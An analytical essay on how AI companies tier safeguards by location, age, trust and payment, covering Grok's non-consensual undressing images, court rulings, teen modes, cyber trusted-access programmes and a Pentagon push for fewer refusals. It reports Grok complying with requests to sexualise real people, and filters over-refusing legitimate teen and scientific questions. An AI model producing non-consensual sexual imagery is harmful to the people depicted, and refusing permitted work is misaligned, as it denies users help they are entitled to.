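Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which people can use on its own website and app or inside X. At the end of December 2025, Musk announced that X users could edit pictures posted on the network with Grok. Many used it to digitally undress real people. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia blocked it the next day.

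In *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, Kapoor (2026) quotes the new restrictions X announced on January 14. X said it had stopped "the Grok account", which replies to users in public posts, from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. This block applied to every user, whatever their country. X also said it would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar attire "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The geoblock covered the Grok account and the Grok chat feature within X. As X worded them, neither measure covered Grok's separate website and app.

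The next morning the Associated Press found the editing tool still open to free users through X's "Edit image" button and on the website and app. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) also reports that a free account in California could still generate pictures of people in bikinis. That result is consistent with the geoblock, which X had promised only where the images were illegal. But free access through the button seemed to conflict with xAI's statement that only paying subscribers could now create or edit images.

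Reuters ran a larger test, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked it to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often added that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 between January 27 and 28. The reporters sent identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. By then Grok's public account had stopped producing sexualised pictures on the earlier scale, so the restrictions had some effect where Grok's pictures had the largest audience.

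Reuters did not separate the British results from the American ones, so its test can't show whether the geoblock worked in Britain. But its second round of tests does undermine a claim xAI's lawyers made in March. They wrote that "stringent technical safeguards" against images of real people in revealing attire had applied worldwide since at least January 20, a week before that round. Such safeguards would in effect have replaced the geoblock with one strict rule for everyone.

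X did not publish a list of the places where it considered the images illegal, so users could find out only by trying a request. Its own lawyers would have had to interpret the law of every country, and the accuracy of this kind of geoblock depends on how well the company does that.

### The person in the picture may live somewhere else

Suppose a man in a country with no relevant law asks Grok to digitally undress a former classmate who lives in Utrecht. The geoblock lets the request through because it checks only his location, even though she is the one harmed.

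Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online abuse, took the companies to court on behalf of people like her. On the day xAI's lawyers denied that Grok could produce such material, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and got back a video of him undressing. On March 26 the judge ruled that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked. She or he barred xAI from digitally undressing "persons resident in the Netherlands", partially or wholly, without their express consent, and set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The companies had argued that users make the pictures and that Grok is only their tool. Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the judge held that the companies must prevent unlawful output even though other people write the prompts.

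The order applies according to where the person in the picture lives, wherever the user is. The judge reasoned that when X helps spread such images of Dutch people abroad, the damage still occurs in the Netherlands. The judge declined to rule on whether it was lawful to spread sexual images of invented children outside the country, because no Dutch resident appears in them.

xAI can't tell from a photograph where someone lives. Offlimits (2026) therefore argues that xAI may no longer offer the undressing function anywhere in the world, and its lawyer Karlijn Han made the same point in Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*. That is the winning side's reading. The order would, on its own terms, let Grok undress a Texan. To use that freedom safely, though, xAI would have to identify every face and look up a home address, which would be a worse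 invasion of privacy than many of the pictures.

Self-government best defends rules whose effects stay within the country, such as a limit on what adults may read. It can't settle a case in which one country's permissive rule exposes another country's residents to harm. A defender of self-government might object that a judge in Amsterdam has now made a rule for Texans, who have no vote in the Netherlands. But the user in Texas has already affected a woman in Utrecht, who has no vote in Texas either.

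### The EU ban and the open investigations

On December 2, 2026, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, began to ban AI "nudification" across the EU. The text, quoted by Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A companion clause covers child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

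The ban covers more than apps built to undress people. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it also applies to systems that companies put on the EU market without reasonable safety measures against such use, which would include a general chatbot like Grok. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

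The EU ban is narrower in one respect than X's January announcement. The announcement mentioned bikinis and underwear, while the ban refers to intimate parts and explicit activities. On a plain reading, the ban does not cover a faked picture of a colleague in a bikini, of the kind Reuters repeatedly obtained. The Dutch judge covered partial undressing by relying on the GDPR, which treats using someone's photograph as processing personal data.

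The rules and measures also differ in whose location matters:

| Rule or measure | Whose location matters | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| X's editing block | Nobody's | Editing real people into revealing clothing through the Grok account |
| X's geoblock | The user's | Generating real people in bikinis, underwear and similar attire, where illegal |
| Amsterdam order on undressing | The person in the picture | Partial or full undressing without express consent |
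| UK Online Safety Act | The viewer's | Content illegal in the UK, on the services the Act covers |
| EU nudification ban | Chiefly that of the market or of whoever uses the system | Intimate parts or explicit activities without explicit consent, and child sexual abuse material |

Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. It says the Online Safety Act protects people in the UK and "does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see". This respects other countries' choices, but it also means the Act does little for a British woman if a user abroad makes a picture of her that only people abroad see.

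British law has a second gap. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography, so many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it. On February 3, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, which left only X to investigate. In October Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom dropped age checks from the main inquiry after X changed its systems, and will now focus on illegal content and complaints.

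The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission still hadn't reached a decision on December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. Vergnolle thinks Europe probably needs to enforce its existing rules more than it needs new ones.

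The ban's first days give her some support. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it. Earlier in the year, Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* reported that, according to a national regulator, the EU had not fully defined how national authorities and the European AI Office would divide the work. A country that has passed a law but can't yet enforce it has not put its own safeguards into effect.

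### What Meta offered Europeans and Americans

In April 2025 Meta told adults in the EU that it would train its AI models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts and on their conversations with its chatbot. It sent them notices with a link to an objection form and promised to honour every objection. Training began in late May, after a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop it.

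Meta offered the form because it relied on its "legitimate interests" instead of asking for consent, and the GDPR gives people a right to object when a company does that. The form gave only partial protection, since Meta said it might still use a photograph of an objector that somebody else had posted publicly.

US users got no equivalent opt-out form, though they could make their posts private or delete them. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and California's privacy law, one of the strongest state laws, does not cover information that people have made public themselves. In 2024 Australian senators asked a Meta privacy director why Australians had no opt-out either, and she said the European opt-out was a response to European law.

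The self-government argument fits the European case well, because an elected parliament and the member states' governments passed a law and a foreign company changed its behaviour. But it doesn't explain why Americans don't get the same form, since no US law stops Meta from offering it to them. Local law usually sets the least a company must do, and a company that does no more has made its own decision, probably about money. Meta may have a respectable commercial reason for not offering the form, but it isn't deferring to American voters.

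### OpenAI's local versions

In a February 2026 policy, OpenAI tried to set out how far it will adapt its products. The policy builds on the Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Some rules apply to every deployment, including those OpenAI builds with governments. The company says it will not let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance, or be used for manipulation or to erode participation in civic life, and it promises to safeguard people's privacy.

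OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. It says people should have easy access to trustworthy information critical to their safety. A local version may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it will tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. It will also mark anything it adds. Its current pilot, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum, is uncontroversial.

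Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42*, reported a harder case on the day OpenAI published the policy. OpenAI was working on a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with G42, an AI conglomerate chaired by the Emirati president's brother. OpenAI would fine-tune it to handle the local dialect and possibly to restrict some content. A person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with notices wherever Emirati law restricts an answer.

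Respect for local law can't justify a chatbot that takes the ruler's side, because that is a customer's preference and not a legal duty. A simpler defence is that a ministry's press office already presents its government's views, so a ministry could reasonably want drafting software that does the same. That defence is sound while officials use the tool for official work, but it would fail if the government put the same chatbot in schools or public services, where people might take its answers as neutral. OpenAI's promises about balanced facts and notices cover its own consumer products, so they might not protect those people, although the ban on manipulation would still apply.

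Even ordinary ChatGPT could face laws that OpenAI can't obey without breaking its own rules:

- Albergotti imagines a country that bans the "promotion" of LGBTQ content, where ChatGPT tells a user that a question about gay rights breaks the law. If the user needs to know how to avoid arrest or find HIV treatment, OpenAI has also promised easy access to safety-critical information.
- A government could forbid the notice as well as the content, since a message about missing information tells readers that there is something to look for.
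- A government could demand the names of people whose questions triggered a restriction, which would turn a censorship filter into a surveillance tool.
- Enough omissions can change the balance of the facts, even if every remaining sentence is true and every gap has a label.

OpenAI says that localization will not override its binding rules. If a law directly contradicts one of them, the company would have to refuse to comply and perhaps withdraw from the country. That would be expensive in the UAE. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in 2025, and Albergotti reports that the country could matter again to OpenAI's fundraising. The policy doesn't specify who would decide whether to refuse or withdraw, or whether the company would tell users.

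### Laws without consent and places without laws

The case for local rules depends on people having some say in them, and Emiratis have very little. Their national assembly is mainly advisory. The rulers appoint half its members and select the electorate that chooses the rest. Around nine in ten residents are foreigners, who have no vote. Emirati law also punishes people who mock the state or its leaders online.

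Even so, the American political theorist Michael Walzer gives a reason to defer in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980). He argues that outsiders should normally presume that a people and its government fit together, because outsiders seldom know enough about a country's history to judge. He makes an exception for extreme cases such as massacre. A company with staff in California is the kind of ill-informed outsider he describes, and its executives have no better claim to rule Emiratis than the royal family has. Residents might also prefer a restricted chatbot to none.

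Walzer was writing about military intervention, however. A company that declines to build a censored product doesn't invade or overrule anyone, so it needs much less justification than an army does. A government also can't defend a ban on criticising it by appealing to self-government, because people who may not discuss their rulers can't govern themselves. This objection would apply equally to an elected majority that tried to silence the opposition.

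A law is not necessarily suspect just because an unelected ruler made it. If an autocracy banned nudification tools, the ban would protect people there from one another, and a company could comply with little hesitation. Popular consent matters far more for laws that protect rulers from their people. Democracies also make rules for people who can't vote in them, as the EU did when it relaxed some of the AI Act's safeguards for systems used at its borders.

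Where a country has no relevant law, a company's promise to follow local rules doesn't restrict it. A parliament may have passed no law because it considered the question and chose freedom, or because it is deadlocked, short of expert staff or slow. The EU has one of the busiest legislatures in this field, yet its specific ban on a harm that had been seen worldwide in January 2026 did not apply until that December. With its geoblock, X treated the absence of a law as permission in every case, so people with the slowest legislatures got the weakest protection.

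## The case for sorting by age and by trust

Citizenship and location are poor predictors of how easily a chatbot could hurt someone, or of what that person would do with a powerful model. Age and professional record are better predictors, though still rough ones. Defenders of age tiers and trust tiers argue that a single rule for everyone can be unfair, because limits strict enough to protect a lonely 13-year-old would stop a security engineer from working. They would give more protection to people who are easier to harm and more freedom to people who have shown good reason for it.

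The argument for protecting minors rests on vulnerability. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argued that people owe special care to those who depend most on what they do. On that view, a parent's duty comes from the child's dependence, and a company takes on a similar, lesser duty if children confide in its product. The argument for giving some adults more freedom rests on evidence about conduct. A locksmith may carry tools that would look suspicious in a stranger's car, because the locksmith has a trade, is identifiable and has a reputation to lose.

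### What changes on a minor's account

Since August 2026, OpenAI has put minors into a separate version of its chatbot, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version is for users who give an age from 13 to 17 or who OpenAI's software estimates are under 18. It is stricter about self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual or graphic content. OpenAI's rules also forbid it to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It reminds users to take breaks and steers students who seem to be dodging homework towards step-by-step help.

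Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can block use at certain hours and switch on study mode at others. OpenAI also alerts them in a few high-risk situations and is adding signs of an eating disorder to the list. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide but should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even in fiction. If a minor seems suicidal, the company will try to contact the parents. If it can't reach them and the danger is imminent, it will try to contact the authorities.

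OpenAI began estimating ages on its consumer plans in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a second reason for this, that finding the minors lets the company "treat adults like adults". When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teen rules and lets adults prove their age. This is the reverse of the border camera's default, but it has its own drawback, since an adult whom the software misjudges must submit a selfie or an identity document to regain their earlier access.

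Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, chose a blunter rule. In November 2025, after several families had sued it over teenagers' deaths and self-harm, it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters and offered them tools for making stories and videos instead. OpenAI could remove the companion behaviour and still have a useful chatbot, but companionship was Character.AI's main product.

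The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in effect since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as bots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Its most important protection applies to users of all ages. A company may not offer a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users in danger to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human, the company must say that it isn't one.

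When the company knows a user is a minor, the law also requires it to tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the bot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

This extra protection for minors is limited. Read literally, it doesn't cover written sexual role-play with a 15-year-old as long as the bot never tells the user to do anything, though OpenAI's own rules forbid such role-play. The duties also begin only when a company "knows" that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. California has since gone further. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills that, among other things, limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts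 laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

The teen tier starts at 13 because of federal law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires a parent's verifiable consent before an online service collects personal data from children under 13, so most companies exclude them. Congress chose that age with marketing data in mind and made no finding about when children can cope with a chatbot.

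The First Amendment limits how much further a state can go. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because minors have speech rights too. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it let Texas require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. A chatbot's answer to a 16-year-old's question about sex or self-harm falls somewhere between those cases. Companies can voluntarily adopt limits that a court might not let a legislature impose.

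### Why an age tier may be fairer than a citizenship tier

The American philosopher Norman Daniels worked out the best-known defence of age rules in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988), a book about health care. Everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so a health service that spends more on 80-year-olds than on 20-year-olds isn't favouring one set of people over another. Daniels tests such rules by asking how people would spread a fixed lifetime share of care over their own lives if they didn't know how old they were. Whatever they would choose is fair between the young and the old.

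People in that position would probably accept strict chatbot rules on self-harm between 13 and 17, because they would lose some freedom for five years but be more likely to survive them. The same reasoning doesn't justify the border camera's rules, which sort people by citizenship. Most people keep the citizenship they were born with, so those rules keep them in the same tier for life.

Juliana Bidadanure, a political philosopher, accepts much of this in *Justice Across Ages* (2021) but thinks equality over whole lifetimes is not enough. She discusses the philosopher Dennis McKerlie's example of a society where nobles and peasants swap places at regular intervals. Everyone fares equally well over a lifetime, yet at any moment half the population is subordinate to the other half. Bidadanure concludes that people of different ages should also relate as equals at any given time, so a rule is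 suspect if it demeans the young, shuts them out or leaves them at someone else's mercy. A filter on violent content is easier to defend by that standard than a feature that gives parents power over a teenager.

The argument that sorting by age is fair because everyone is a child once also works only for safeguards that end when childhood does. A content filter can be removed on an 18th birthday, but a message to a parent about a teenager's private thoughts can't be taken back, and the border agency keeps a child visitor's photograph for up to 75 years.

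Age is a stand-in for vulnerability. A 45-year-old in a manic episode may need a cautious chatbot more than a steady 17-year-old does. That is a good reason to apply the most important protections at every age, as California does with its suicide protocol, and to use the age tier for the rest.

### Privacy, help and paternalism

The most serious objection is to the parental alerts. Under the controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025, parents can't read a linked teenager's conversations, but the company's systems and trained reviewers can alert them to signs of serious danger. Some teenagers are in danger because of their parents. A girl whose father hits her, or a gay boy whose family would throw him out, has good reason to fear even an alert with few details, because it will prompt questions at home.

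Fear of disclosure can keep teenagers away from help they need. Diane Reddy, Raymond Fleming and Carolyne Swain surveyed 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin for *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services* (2002). Of these girls, 59% said that if the clinics had to tell their parents they were seeking contraceptives, they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services or delay testing or treatment for infections. The girls were reporting what they intended to do, and those who had already chosen a confidential clinic probably care about secrecy more than most. It is still plausible that notification would deter some teenagers, and they can leave a chatbot far more easily than a clinic.

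In California, a sufficiently mature minor aged 12 or over can consent to outpatient counselling. The therapist must involve a parent unless, after talking to the minor, the therapist judges that this would be inappropriate. A reviewer at OpenAI sees a conversation and a linked parent account, but has no comparable way to ask the teenager what would happen at home.

Doctors and therapists break confidence to save a life, so alerting parents to an imminent suicide attempt seems right. The case for alerting them to an eating disorder is less clear. Secrecy can be part of the illness, and the best-supported treatment for adolescent anorexia relies on parents, but a family's comments about weight can also contribute to the problem.

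Filters can also keep teenagers from getting help. A filter for sexual content may block a question about contraception or abuse, and one for self-harm may block a question from someone worried about a friend. OpenAI has started publishing tests of how its models handle sensitive conversations with minors. It would be just as useful to measure how often the chatbot turns away a teenager who needed an answer, because a company that counts only harmful answers can improve its score by refusing more.

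The complaint about paternalism is strongest for the oldest teenagers. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has signed but not ratified, tells governments to respect parents' guidance in line with a child's "evolving capacities". One tier for everyone from 13 to 17 treats a child starting secondary school the same as someone a few months from voting. Loosening the rules in stages, as many places do with driving licences, would be an improvement, but it would require software to tell 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, which is harder than telling children from adults.

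### Proving a good reason

Security work shows why a company might want to know more about an adult user too. To show that a software flaw matters, an engineer often has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. A criminal would make the same request in the same words. Always refusing would deprive defenders of a tool, but always agreeing would help so many attackers that defenders may be worse off. Because the request alone doesn't show who is asking, OpenAI and Anthropic look at the account.

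| Company and tier | Who may apply | What the tier loosens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work, on some models; the newest keep their standard limits |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development, with access to specialised cyber models |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a reported flaw is real |
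| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and flight software |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, pay for a plan, and log in with a physical security key, according to OpenAI. The applicant must also pass an identity check, which includes government ID according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Approval does not turn Daybreak on automatically. In OpenAI's coding app, for example, an approved user must turn it on before making a request.

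Anthropic asks individuals for a photo ID and sometimes a live selfie under its *Cyber Verification Program*. Organisations that want Red Team Access must say that they run background checks and must offer evidence of their work, such as testers' professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

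Proof of identity makes misuse traceable, which should deter anyone with a career to lose, though it doesn't show that a person has good intentions. A physical security key helps stop a thief from taking over a trusted person's account.

This arrangement benefits the verified tester and everyone whose software the tester repairs. The risk falls on the owners of any system a dishonest tester could attack. They take no part in the approval and may not know that the programme exists.

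Testers also give up some privacy. Anthropic generally requires them to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. Testers therefore get looser limits on use in exchange for more monitoring. That is a reasonable trade when they choose it, and it protects other people better than a promise from the tester would.

Public bodies license pharmacists and pilots under published rules and usually have to hear appeals, but a company that licenses hackers has no such duty. According to OpenAI, its support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI once removed some individual users' access through its own technical error. It apologised but told them to apply again, with no guarantee of success. Anthropic lists its evidence in more detail and lets rejected applicants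 try again after seven days, though it can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. Officials have an interest in who may practise attacking power grids. But if a foreign grid operator has more trouble satisfying them than an American one does, their involvement could make nationality a factor again in a tier that is supposed to depend on conduct.

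### When trust becomes something to buy

Neither company gives verified access to free accounts, and OpenAI says that a purchase "alone does not guarantee access". Payment leaves a trail that helps to identify a customer, but an ID check and a physical key do that better, so the paid plan adds little evidence and mostly excludes people who can't afford it. One test for telling trust from privilege is whether the company would accept the same evidence from someone who paid nothing. OpenAI comes closer to passing with the scheme described in its *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, which invites nonprofits, critical infrastructure organisations and volunteers who maintain open-source software to seek subsidised access.

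Access is more restricted in biology, where OpenAI's programme for life scientists, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, takes only organisations. Applicants must show an institutional affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and must have controls against misuse by insiders. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. It offers a stronger specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, to eligible organisations worldwide.

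Individual scientists have complained about this on OpenAI's user forum, in a thread called *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. A self-described virologist in Taiwan reports that the system blocked a question about whether a cell's acidity changes during a viral infection. The university has no institutional account, so its researchers pay for their own. A doctoral student in the United States reports losing help with half of their work, and suggests checking individuals' transcripts, grants and publications every year. The posters are anonymous and the thread attracts people with grievances, so it can't show how often the filters block ordinary science. But under the rule, a working virologist with a personal account can't apply, however good the evidence.

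OpenAI has a better reason for excluding individuals in biology than in cybersecurity. Nobody can recall an engineered virus the way engineers can patch a hacked server, and a university has safety officers who can stop a dangerous project in the laboratory. That reason applies to growing or altering pathogens, but it doesn't explain why a diabetes researcher or someone proofreading a manuscript should need an institution, as others in the thread say they do.

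Anthropic has also tried an approach that depends less on who the user is. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, where an attacker can steer the model. Far more people can safely use a product that returns only a finished patch or a security alert. Such a product is useful to a small hospital that needs its software fixed, but of little help to a researcher whose work is asking open-ended questions.

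### Paying for privacy

Consumer and business accounts can run on the same model under very different data terms. OpenAI has used conversations from its free and individual paid plans to improve its models unless the user opts out, but it does not train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic moved towards a similar division in August 2025, when it asked consumers to choose whether it could train on their chats. The switch was already set to yes, and Anthropic extended storage from 30 days to as much as five years for those who agreed. The change did not apply to business or developer accounts.

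A legal dispute showed how much the division between account types can matter. In May 2025, a federal court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered free and individual paid accounts, including deleted chats, but not enterprise and education customers or developers who had agreements under which OpenAI stored nothing. It lapsed that September.

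Companies have a fair reason to demand stricter terms, because they hold other people's secrets and may have a legal duty to keep them. But a patient's interest is the same whether she types her symptoms into her own account or her doctor types them into the hospital's. The hospital's tier protects her better because the hospital could negotiate. This difference comes from payment, and no argument from trust or vulnerability supports it. Vulnerability would justify more protection for the individual account, since a person alone with a chatbot is less able than a hospital's lawyers to read the terms or notice a default setting.

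### The same model through a different interface

A company can also attach safeguards to its app and leave them out of its developer interface, which other businesses use to build the model into their own products. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets some rules vary with the product or the user's age, and OpenAI encourages but doesn't require developers to follow certain promises it makes to ChatGPT users. A developer who is building an assistant for a crime novelist or testing a filter needs a model that doesn't have every consumer default.

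The 2026 US elections were a test of this arrangement. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI services in closely fought races, using common Google searches as questions. Gardner (2026), the nonprofit's founder, reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. About 6% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. On these questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

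In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface. This explanation is plausible. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner on Claude.ai, the company's own app, that directs people with voting questions to a nonpartisan information service. It also emphasizes web search, which developers have to switch on. Without search, a model can give last year's deadline, which is the kind of error the study found.

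The nonprofit told NPR that it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the missing safeguards explain little of the gap between Claude and ChatGPT. The explanation is also less convincing because companies have given it before. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that two companies gave the same answer to its earlier test, and that Anthropic said then that it would add its safeguards to the chatbot first and hoped to add them to the developer interface later.

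Even if Anthropic is right about the test, voters use the developer interface without knowing it, through apps that other businesses have built on Claude. Anthropic has checked the developer's status and agreed terms with the developer, but it has no agreement with a voter who goes to the polls on the wrong day because of the app's answer. California's companion chatbot law handles this better. It places its duties on whoever offers the chatbot to the public, so an app maker can't escape them by blaming the model's supplier.

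### The Pentagon's request for fewer refusals

Governments buy special terms too. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to build AI prototypes for the US military in a deal worth up to $200 million over two years. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon sought a custom model with "minimal refusal rates" in an expanded version of the contract, which The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit.

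OpenAI denies that it agreed. A spokesman said the document appeared to be an early draft, that the company rejected the wording and that the department took it out. Several facts cast doubt on this account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of a contract version with the same number. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the released version was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate. Officials sometimes release the wrong file, so the documents show what the Pentagon asked for but don't settle whether OpenAI agreed to it.

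There is some case for giving military users different safeguards. Companies design their models' refusals for the public, and a model that refuses at any mention of weapons is little use to a military planner. In June 2025 Anthropic advertised versions of Claude for national security agencies that refused less often when handling classified material. Soldiers' identities are also easy to verify, and military law applies to their conduct.

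The cybersecurity tiers, however, loosen particular tasks and keep others forbidden. Under a target for the overall refusal rate, every refusal counts as a defect, including justified ones. Verified testers can lose their access if they misuse it, but OpenAI would find it hard to cut off the Pentagon for misuse, since the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after Anthropic insisted on limits. The military would gain a tool that refuses less, and the risk would fall on the people it watches or targets, who have no account with OpenAI and are unlikely to learn which model worked on their file.

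## The case for the same basic protections for everyone

Protections based on membership, local law or a professional record all depend on a tie to a state or a company. Supporters of universal protection start with people who have no such tie, such as a journalist in Nairobi whose calls a European spy agency intercepts, or an asylum seeker whose answers a program scores for honesty. A wrong face match at an airport harms a Brazilian traveler as much as an American one. Supporters hold that privacy, due process and freedom from arbitrary decisions belong to every person, so anyone who uses power over people owes them these protections regardless of their citizenship.

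A state could give everyone the same basic protections and still reserve for citizens the vote, the right to enter and stay, and priority for pensions and public housing. It could also check visas and deport people who have no right to remain, as long as it met the same basic standard while doing so.

### Rights that don't depend on membership

In *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013), the political theorist Joseph Carens sorts rights into two groups. A state owes some rights only to people who live in its society, whose claims grow stronger the longer they stay. It owes others, which he calls general human rights, to anyone within its jurisdiction. For example, French police must protect an American tourist from robbery, and a French court must give her a fair trial if she is accused of robbery, whether or not she pays French taxes.

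Carens also saw that a right is of little use to someone who is afraid to claim it. An unauthorised migrant who reports a robbery may end up in deportation proceedings. He therefore proposes a "firewall" that would stop hospitals, schools and police from telling immigration officials what they learn in the course of protecting people's basic rights. In an AI system, the firewall could be a rule about who can access the data. A hospital that uses face recognition at its front desk can keep the matches private or send them to an immigration agency, and the patient would see no difference.

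The American legal scholar Linda Bosniak explains in *The Citizen and the Alien* (2006) why it is hard to separate immigration control from the protections owed to everyone. A noncitizen inside a country lives under two sets of rules. One decides who may enter and stay, and the other protects everybody in the territory. Some people would confine the first set to admission and deportation, while others think it may shape how the state treats noncitizens everywhere. Many liberals want a country to be strict at its border and inclusive within it, but Bosniak doubts that this compromise is stable, because noncitizens live with the threat of deportation at home and at work. A border photograph falls under the first set of rules when an officer uses it to confirm an arrival, and under the second when a detective searches it 20 years later to identify a burglar.

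People who can't vote on a system also have a stronger need for protection from it. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued that courts should look harder at laws that burden noncitizens, because legislators have little reason to listen to them. In a 1949 Supreme Court case about advertising on lorries, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that officials who may choose a few people to bear a rule can "escape the political retribution that might be visited upon them" if the rule covered many. When a US senator asks voters about airport cameras, the answers come from citizens, whose photographs the border agency deletes.

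Noncitizens have some advocates. American universities lobby for foreign students, airlines lobby for tourists, and governments complain on behalf of their nationals. But the people most exposed to the state have the weakest advocates, since an asylum seeker has no employer in the country and may be fleeing the government that would otherwise speak up for them.

### What the treaties promise

The main legal text on the universal side is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966 that the United States ratified in 1992. Three of its articles matter most for AI systems:

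- Article 2 obliges each state to "respect and to ensure" the Covenant's rights to everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", without distinctions such as national origin or "other status".
- Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with anyone's privacy, family, home or correspondence.
- Article 26 entitles all persons to the equal protection of the law.

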